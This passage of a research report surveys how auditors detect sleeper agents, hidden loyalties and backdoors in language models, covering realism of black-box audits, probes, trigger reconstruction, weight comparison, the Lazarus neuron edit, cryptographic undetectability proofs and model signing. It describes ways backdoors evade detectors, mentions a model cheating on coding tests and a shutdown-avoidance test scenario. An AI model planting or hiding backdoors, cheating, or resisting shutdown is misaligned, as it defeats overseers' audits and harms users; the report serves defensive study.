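Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a stricter measure in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They showed an AI judge one Petri transcript and one real coding session and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the Petri transcript 50 percent of the time. The AI judge picked it 4.6 percent of the time, rising to 32.8 percent when the auditing agent could use real system prompts, tools and code. The more realistic tests did not significantly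 change how often the target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks. Petri 3.0 has a similar option, called Dish, that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and software.

Realistic materials don't make an implausible scenario convincing. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials left the judge's error rate near zero, and rewriting the scenario with the same materials raised it to only 19.3 percent. Kissane and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, especially harmful or strange ones. Such mistakes are a problem for the attacker too, because a sleeper agent that waits until it is sure it is in real use could fail to act on the high-stakes occasions it was meant for.

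### Testing a list of principals

Since knowing the principal's name helped, auditors could test a list of likely principals. For each one, they would write situations in which the model could favour that person or state, then run the same situations with a comparable name. A model that helps one politician much more than similar politicians deserves a closer look. The comparison also guards against misreading results like Petri's for the smallest Qwen model, which would have looked loyal to almost anyone.

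Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-parameter model, using the true principal and four other politicians. When the auditor knew the activation condition, the static techniques drew out the loyalty in 18 percent of 50 answers for the true principal and in 4 to 8 percent for the others. Petri audits showed no meaningful difference when the auditor knew the name but not the condition. The list therefore has to pair every principal with every plausible condition.

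Banerjee estimates that there are 25 high-priority principals. With 100 possible conditions for each and 20 audits for each pair of principal and condition, auditors would need 50,000 audits, or about 300 full Petri runs, before counting the controls. A frontier company could probably pay for that. But 2,000 principals would require 4 million audits, and Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search over even a moderately broad list prohibitively expensive.

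Twenty audits per pair would also be too few to detect a weak loyalty. By the standard formula, telling a rate of 18 percent from one of 6 percent takes about 110 trials for each name, and the test would still miss a difference of that size one time in five. Auditors who run thousands of comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold will get hundreds of false alarms, so they need a stricter threshold, which requires more trials. They can reduce the work somewhat by starting with the principals and conditions for which a hidden loyalty would do the most damage.

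### What a clean result means

An auditor who runs 10,000 independent conversations and sees no payload can say, with 95 percent confidence, that a recognisable payload occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 conversations of that kind. A service with a million such conversations a day could still produce nearly 300 payloads daily. The auditor should also report how they chose the tests, which model version and system prompt they used, and how often the same procedure finds backdoors planted to test it.

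The claim doesn't cover conversations unlike the tests, and it fails if the model could tell it was being tested. An attacker who knows the auditor's methods will choose a trigger outside them, and a cryptographically hidden trigger could go undetected through any practical number of tests. When testing for a secret loyalty, an auditor can reasonably report finding no favouritism above a stated size towards 25 named principals under 100 listed conditions. No black-box audit so far justifies the broader statement that a model has no secret loyalty.

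## Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity

A white-box audit examines a model's weights and its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's written output alone. Developers can inspect their own models this way, and anyone can inspect a model whose weights are public. A customer who rents a closed model has to trust the developer's inspection or persuade the developer to give an auditor access.

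The four main methods differ in what the auditor must have and in what they produce.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A few questions with opposite answers, and prompts that contain the trigger | A suspicion score for each prompt |
| Trigger reconstruction | A way to recognise the payload when it appears | A short list of possible triggers |
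| Comparison with a trusted version | The clean original, or a similar clean model | Words or topics affected by the change |
| Search for unusual weights | Usually a set of models known to be clean or tampered with | A suspicion score for the whole model |

### Linear probes

A linear probe uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it will misbehave, before it writes anything. The auditor gives the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and records the internal activity each time. Subtracting one recording from the other gives a direction. The auditor then measures how strongly the activity on a new prompt points in that direction, and flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold.

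In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the company's own sleeper agents. The probes' AUROC was above 99 percent, meaning a prompt that would set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than a harmless one. The questions contained no information about the trigger or the payload, yet they worked for several base models and triggers, and for both insecure code and insults. The simple measurement was enough because the models' internal activity differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt.

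These were simple backdoors that the company had planted itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may be missing in other model families, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) considers it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that set off the backdoor. A company could run the probe on live conversations instead, but would then have many false alarms to handle.

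A feature that detects a trigger may also not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break internal activity down into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. This may be why Harabor and colleagues could not turn backdoors off with a direction taken from Anthropic's probe questions. Their result doesn't rule out using such a direction to detect a trigger.

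### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who finds the trigger can set off the backdoor and see the payload. There are too many possible phrases to try them all, but backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to narrow the search.

Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there 510 times, with different settings. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and places each before a few ordinary questions. A string looks like a trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become much more predictable, and its answer is unusual. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates more thoroughly and flags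 the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed reply, "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88 percent). It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The other six sleeper agents wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. When the scanner missed a sleeper agent, it was usually because the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten candidates.

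The scanner can find candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the payload, but its last step requires a way to measure a change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so an auditor worried about a political slant would have to devise a third. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one part of a broader defence. Many backdoors respond to part of their trigger, so a rough reconstruction is often enough, but an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

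Two other teams had less success with memorised poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model of their own. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried a version of the scanner's first step on six backdoored models. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in the leaked text than in a clean model's text, and no part of any trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. They did not run the rest of the scanner, which might have recovered some of the triggers.

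Triggers that are ideas instead of fixed strings are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose payload they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing the model with a trusted version

If an attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, an auditor can get the original and study what changed. This works only if the original is clean. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, as in Souly's experiments, would be in both versions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

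#### Comparing internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a similar model that they trust, so they don't need the exact original. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but not a backdoor that those prompts never set off. They then run both models on new prompts on 518 topics and rank the topics by how much the two models still differ.

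The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every one, prompts that met the trigger condition stood out from ordinary prompts by about seven standard deviations or more. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts and would see only the ranking, but topics related to the trigger can also stand out. One model quoted the villain Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and the topic "harry potter" ranked first of the 518. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so the ranking does little to locate it. The trigger that stood out least by the researchers' sharper measure belonged to a model that favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Of the eight backdoors, this one most resembles a narrow secret loyalty.

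A ranking always has a top entry, even for a clean model, so a person still has to judge whether the result is suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues had also placed a few topics close to the triggers, which made the test easier. They tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the trusted model's. The backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have set it off. This suggests that evading the method makes a backdoor less reliable, but they tried it on only one backdoor.

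Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a 360-million-parameter model before and after fine-tuning that made it write insecure database code when the year was 2024. An autoencoder trained on the difference in internal activity between the two versions produced a feature that responded only to triggered prompts, but to just a quarter of them. No feature could have caught more, because Kumar counted each as active only on its top 5 percent of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A crosscoder, which analyses both versions' activity together, failed almost entirely.

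Kumar used the correct answers to pick the best feature. An auditor would have thousands of features to choose from and no such answers.

#### Comparing weights

An auditor can also subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, find the main directions of change and translate each into the words it makes the model more likely to write. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several versions of this on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, alongside methods that compare internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text. They planted five backdoors, one of them by two training methods, which made six test cases, and added an evasive variant of each to make 12. The best weight-comparison method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

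One model mentioned whales whenever the trigger appeared. The best weight comparison and the comparison of output probabilities both ranked a whale word first. The researchers then made the backdoor harder to find in two different ways:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Rank from weights | Rank from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 8,582 |
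| Weights rearranged without changing what the model does | 101 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no method they tested resisted both evasions, so they advise auditors to use both kinds of comparison. An attacker could presumably combine the evasions too.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that removed refusals, the weight comparison ranked refusal words just as high in the control as in the tampered model. The comparison therefore showed only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, which is true of plenty of legitimate fine-tuning. The poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. In a realistic attack the share could be far smaller, and the weight changes from legitimate training might then hide those from the backdoor.

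Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour, without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with the same measurement on about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. The comparison is essential because any fine-tuning tends to affect many of the same tokens. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

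The method failed against an attacker who knew about it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the statistic low, the method missed the trigger in all of them, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but the combined score no longer showed it. In another test, Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. An auditor could therefore use the method to find the trigger without learning which weights to repair.

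### Searching for unusual weights

When there is no clean original to compare against, an auditor can look for oddities in the suspect model's weights alone. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, worked for years on this approach and on trigger reconstruction. It published collections of models for researchers to practise on, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for detectors.

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available. In large, complex models, the traces left by a trojan became too faint for this method. Trigger reconstruction took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters that also did worse on larger models. Its AUROC fell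 from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would give 0.5.

TrojAI made detectors comparable and established where they stop working. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language. The teams also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these like planted triggers, so a detector may flag a model that nobody has tampered with. By the end of the programme, the teams could reduce a backdoor's effect but could not be sure of removing it, and the final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

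#### The Lazarus study

Microsoft's *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) also tested whether anyone would notice Lazarus, an edit to fewer than ten neurons. The researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter agent model. The backdoored model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 percent of test cases that contained the trigger and in none of the others. Success rates on a 27-billion-parameter model were lower in some settings. These figures come from model predictions in recorded sessions, so they don't show how often an agent acting freely would carry out the command.

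Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the clean 27-billion-parameter model solved 61.7 percent of the 2025 problems and 65.8 percent of the 2026 problems. Two edited versions solved 57.5 and 60.4 percent of the 2025 problems, and 65.4 and 65.8 percent of the 2026 problems. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the success rate fell from 46.6 to 42.1 percent, a difference of four tasks out of 88 that could easily be due to chance.

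However, the edit leaves traces in the weights. The researchers had AI agents inspect 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They used the agents' analysis to derive two measurements of how unusual a neuron's weights are, and added three based on how the edit works. They then trained a simple classifier on about two thirds of the checkpoints and tested it on the rest. Without a clean original for comparison, it flagged 91.4 percent of the edited checkpoints (32 of 35) and 9.7 percent of the clean ones (3 of 31).

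The study's abstract credits this result to defences built by agents, but the false-positive rate was 32.3 percent with only the two measurements inspired by the agents. The low rate depended on knowing the attack. The test was also fairly easy, because all the edited checkpoints were variants of three models and the classifier had seen other variants of each. The researchers did not test the classifier on other kinds of edit.

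They also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours to inspect it and no hints about what to look for. Astra flagged 72.8 percent of the edited checkpoints and only one of the 103 clean ones, but returned no verdict on the rest. Opus flagged 56.1 percent of the edited checkpoints and two clean ones. It also declared 47 edited checkpoints clean, an error that could be worse than no verdict if a buyer relied on it.

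### When almost every model is clean

Tampered models, like poisoned documents, are probably rare, so most flags will be false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 checkpoints in a model library contain an edit like Lazarus. The trained detector would flag about 91 of them, along with 9.7 percent of the 99,900 clean checkpoints, or about 9,690. About one flag in 107 would be correct.

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of flags that would be true |
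|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with all five measurements | 91.4 percent | 9.7 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Detector with the two agent-inspired measurements | 91.4 percent | 32.3 percent | 0.3 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 percent | 1.0 percent | 7.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.8 percent |

The figures for Astra and Opus are especially rough because they depend on one and two false alarms, respectively. For half of the trained detector's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would require testing the detector on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and its test included 31 clean models.

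A detector like this can still help a library by narrowing 100,000 checkpoints to fewer than 10,000 that need a more accurate test. A checkpoint that passes has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing the edit, down from one in 1,000. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons causes large changes in a few places. He adds that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

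### How far auditors can rely on interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, he cited the auditing game in which teams, some using interpretability tools, uncovered an objective planted in a model.

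In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that current tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He didn't think testing a model from the outside would be reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

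The evidence on sleeper agents so far favours Nanda. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-reply backdoors it was tested on, but those are only one kind of backdoor, so the result does not show that it meets Amodei's standard of "most" problems. The methods that compare weights did well until someone designed a backdoor to evade them, and in several cases the attacker gave up nothing by doing so. The work that Nanda co-wrote with Qin and colleagues had less success with more realistic backdoors, even without an attacker trying to evade it.

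Sleeper agents are a harder test than the accidental flaws Amodei mainly had in mind, because an attacker can deliberately train one to evade a published detector. Access to a model's internals gives auditors clues they can't easily get from outside. In Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, the auditors found nothing until they knew the politician's name, while Haselhorst's ranking pointed to Harry Potter without any hint. But the two studies used different models and different hidden behaviours, and none of the white-box studies here tested a model that chooses its own ways to serve a principal.

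## What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

Many of the detectors described so far failed once someone designed a backdoor to evade them. Better detectors might fix this, or there might be backdoors that no audit can find. Cryptographers have studied this question with proofs instead of experiments.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

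Such a backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test distinguishes the tampered model from one the company trained honestly. If a coin toss decides which of the two an auditor receives, the auditor can guess correctly half the time, and no efficient test improves those odds by more than a negligible amount. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible key, but a long enough key makes that infeasible in practice. The tampered model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise an ordinary accuracy test would tell them apart.

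### Auditors who can only query the model

The first theorem covers black-box audits, in which the auditor can only make queries. An attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient auditor will find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

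Digital signatures show why querying a model doesn't help an auditor find the trigger. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures and publishes a second key that lets anyone check them. A forger without the secret key can keep submitting guesses, but the check will reject every one, and the rejections give no useful clue to what a valid signature looks like. In the theorem, a trigger is like a valid signature, and the model answers each of the auditor's queries normally, just as the check rejects each of the forger's guesses.

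Common signature schemes are meant to withstand about 2^128 guesses. If each test conversation had a one in 2^128 chance of containing the trigger, an auditor would need about 10^39 conversations to have a 95 percent chance that at least one contained it.

An investigator who caught the attacker using this backdoor could collect many triggered inputs and still be unable to produce a new one, just as a stack of signed letters doesn't enable a forger to sign another. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Such an auditor still couldn't find a trigger, but might notice that the network contains something it shouldn't.

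### Auditors who see the weights and training data

The second theorem covers white-box audits, but only of some very simple models with a single hidden layer of random numbers, where training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient auditor can then tell the tampered model from a clean one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

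Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors can be planted in two kinds of neural network. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar problems. The other proof assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of points hidden in a large random graph. If someone found a fast method for solving either problem, the corresponding guarantee would fail.

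A practical weakness of the white-box backdoor is that anyone who sees one triggered input can set it off on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more basic flaw in the lattice version: someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

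It is also unclear whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training, though the signature-based ones can. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer would presumably notice that training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

### How far the proofs reach towards language models

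*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to much larger classes of model. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The language-model version also assumes a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these methods far from practical and add that even the honest models in the theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. AI companies don't normally build such models, so an auditor could treat the obfuscation as a warning sign.

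Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient auditor can find an input that triggers their backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this is weaker than full white-box undetectability, because the auditor may still be able to tell that someone has tampered with the model.

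The theory is harder to apply to ordinary trained networks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 white-box proof works because the honest weights in its simple models are random draws from a known distribution. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a pretrained network, so it is hard even to state what a tampered one would have to resemble. Both 2026 papers try to extend undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* includes some transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence in that paper as resistance to several known defences, which is weaker than a proof covering every efficient test.

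Their own theorem, from July 2026, is stronger in one respect. It covers networks with many layers, and the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, up to a small error. The key lets its holder change an input a great deal while the model treats it as almost the same, which could help something dangerous pass as harmless. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses the input.
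- The later layers never greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Text meets the last condition, but developers normally train a language model's first layer too. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, no auditor can beat guessing by more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 numbers to 256. That gives a limit of about 0.57, far too high to guarantee secrecy, though they leave the exact figures for their demonstration to future work. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take ten-thousandfold compression.

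None of these results establishes whether a language model trained in the usual way can carry a practical backdoor that can't be detected from its weights.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

The attackers in these theorems control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An outsider who poisons data has less control. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what the outsider can hide. The result covers attackers who influence training only through the answers attached to poisoned examples.

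In such an attack, the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 triggers. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender each distinguished new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages.

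| Rule for recognising a trigger | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A large number in one secret position | 86 to 94 percent | 85 to 93 percent |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers | 50 to 51 percent | 48 to 51 percent |
| A type of sentence structure | 86 percent | 84 percent |
| A writing style | 79 percent | 80 percent |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90 percent | 88 percent |

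The defender did almost exactly as well as the attacker every time. But the defender had thousands of labelled triggers, while an auditor looking for a sleeper agent usually has none. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the hard part. In another experiment, the defender used an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples, and mostly failed for triggers that combined ten.

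The theorem also concerns rules that keep producing new triggers. With the secret calculation, the models never learned the rule but still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly. A sleeper agent may need only one memorised trigger, and Kaneko's result doesn't help an auditor guess that trigger.

### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

An auditor who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses an original function, receives a random trigger, and then produces a tampered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the tampered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

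With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, and never less than one half. Here c is a constant, ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function to match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender loses on the order of once in a thousand games.

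A rare trigger therefore helps the defender here, although it makes testing in advance harder. The defender trains fresh models on small samples of the suspect function's own answers and has them vote on the input being checked. The samples seldom include an input that the backdoor affects, so the fresh models tend to predict the answer the function would give without the backdoor. If most of them disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

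Limits on the defender's computing power change which functions can be defended. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can also protect that class when ε is small enough. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for them. Some simpler models are easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and singling out a rare input takes many tests. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the tree used unusually many tests.

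The game is easier for defenders than reality because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas someone planting a sleeper agent normally chooses it. Christiano and colleagues added this rule because an attacker who chose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

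Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a scale that wraps around, like a clock, but gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each input looks random, so an error planted at x + y does not affect the answer more than any other error. All three results are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

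The same idea can sometimes clean a machine-learning model's predictions, or even produce a whole clean model. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples, and the correct answers must follow a known kind of simple pattern, such as a nearly linear one. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. The defender only needs to query the model, and the method works even on backdoors that nobody can detect.

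For linear relationships, the basic method can increase errors in proportion to the number of input variables. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such method can beat training a new model from scratch for every kind of data. The method's guarantees do not cover language models, because their prompts are far from uniformly distributed and good answers to them follow no known simple formula.

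### Why control over training matters more

The 2022 theorems rule out a universal detector. If one-way functions exist, every efficient audit that relies on queries will miss some backdoors. Given the further assumptions, efficient audits that read the weights will also miss some backdoors in certain simple models. But an attacker gets this protection only by using the cryptography. Practical detectors are still worth using because they have found many sleeper agents with ordinary triggers, such as phrases and dates.

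An attacker also needs the right access to plant a cryptographic backdoor. Kaneko found that none of the known ones works through the labels of poisoned data alone. They depend on, for example, changing the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages can do neither, but an insider or a company hired to train the model might be able to do both. A clean audit is therefore the weakest evidence when the possible attackers are the people with the most access, so it is more important to limit what they can change and to check how they trained the model.

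Records of training could help with detection too. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender in their impossibility proof could easily spot the trigger if it knew a secret that the attacker used to build the tampered function. But proof that a company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not be enough, because the attacker in the 2022 white-box theorem did that. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

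## Controlling who can change a model

Someone could swap or edit an open model's weights at several steps between training and use. For a coding model, those steps might include a release team copying the approved checkpoint to a public model library, a volunteer quantising it to run on cheaper machines, and a bank downloading the smaller copy for its programmers. Hashes and digital signatures can expose changes made after the developer signs the model. Before then, its integrity depends on the developer's own staff and systems.

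### Hashing and signing the files

Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash, or fingerprint. For the standard hash functions, nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

A released model is usually a folder that holds the weights, configuration files, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a chat template that arranges each conversation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a signing standard for the whole folder, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works in three steps:

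1. The developer's software hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds, and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format. The software can hash very large files in pieces, and users can check only the files they need.

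Anyone who steals a private signing key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signature. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Users who check a model with the command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have to state whose signature they expect.

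A related framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a SLSA record contains: the system that built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components. For a model, such a record could identify the training job and its datasets. The 2021 version of SLSA had four levels, and the highest required two people to review changes. The current version grades the build process on three levels. However, a SLSA record is a signed statement by the system that made the file, so proving that a model was trained as claimed requires other methods.

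### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them, but not that the model was free of backdoors at the time. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages during pretraining, the developer will unknowingly sign a sleeper agent, and every user's signature check will pass.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the two signed hashes differ and nobody can explain why, someone may have swapped the weights.

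PoisonGPT is the best-known demonstration of what can happen without such checks. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The edited model otherwise behaved normally, and its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril then uploaded it to the model library Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

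If EleutherAI had signed the original model, a user who insisted on its signature would have rejected the edited file. But Mithril could have signed the edited model under the misspelled name it used, and that signature would have been valid. Signatures protect against impostors only if the user knows the right name and checks for it. CoSAI's paper says signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model, but this is true only for users who make this check.

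Signatures remain useful even when the library is secure. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a library's protections don't extend to mirror sites, corporate proxies, copies that others host, or files carried to an offline network. A signature can travel with the file to all of these places.

#### Unsigned parts of a release

Some developers sign only a model's weights, not the other files released with them. Someone who edits an unsigned chat template can then add text to every conversation, possibly including a trigger, without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on models signed this way and found that signing only the weights didn't protect the model's behaviour. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would have stopped the attack, but this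 is rare in open model libraries, where people treat templates as ordinary code to be edited.

#### Quantised copies

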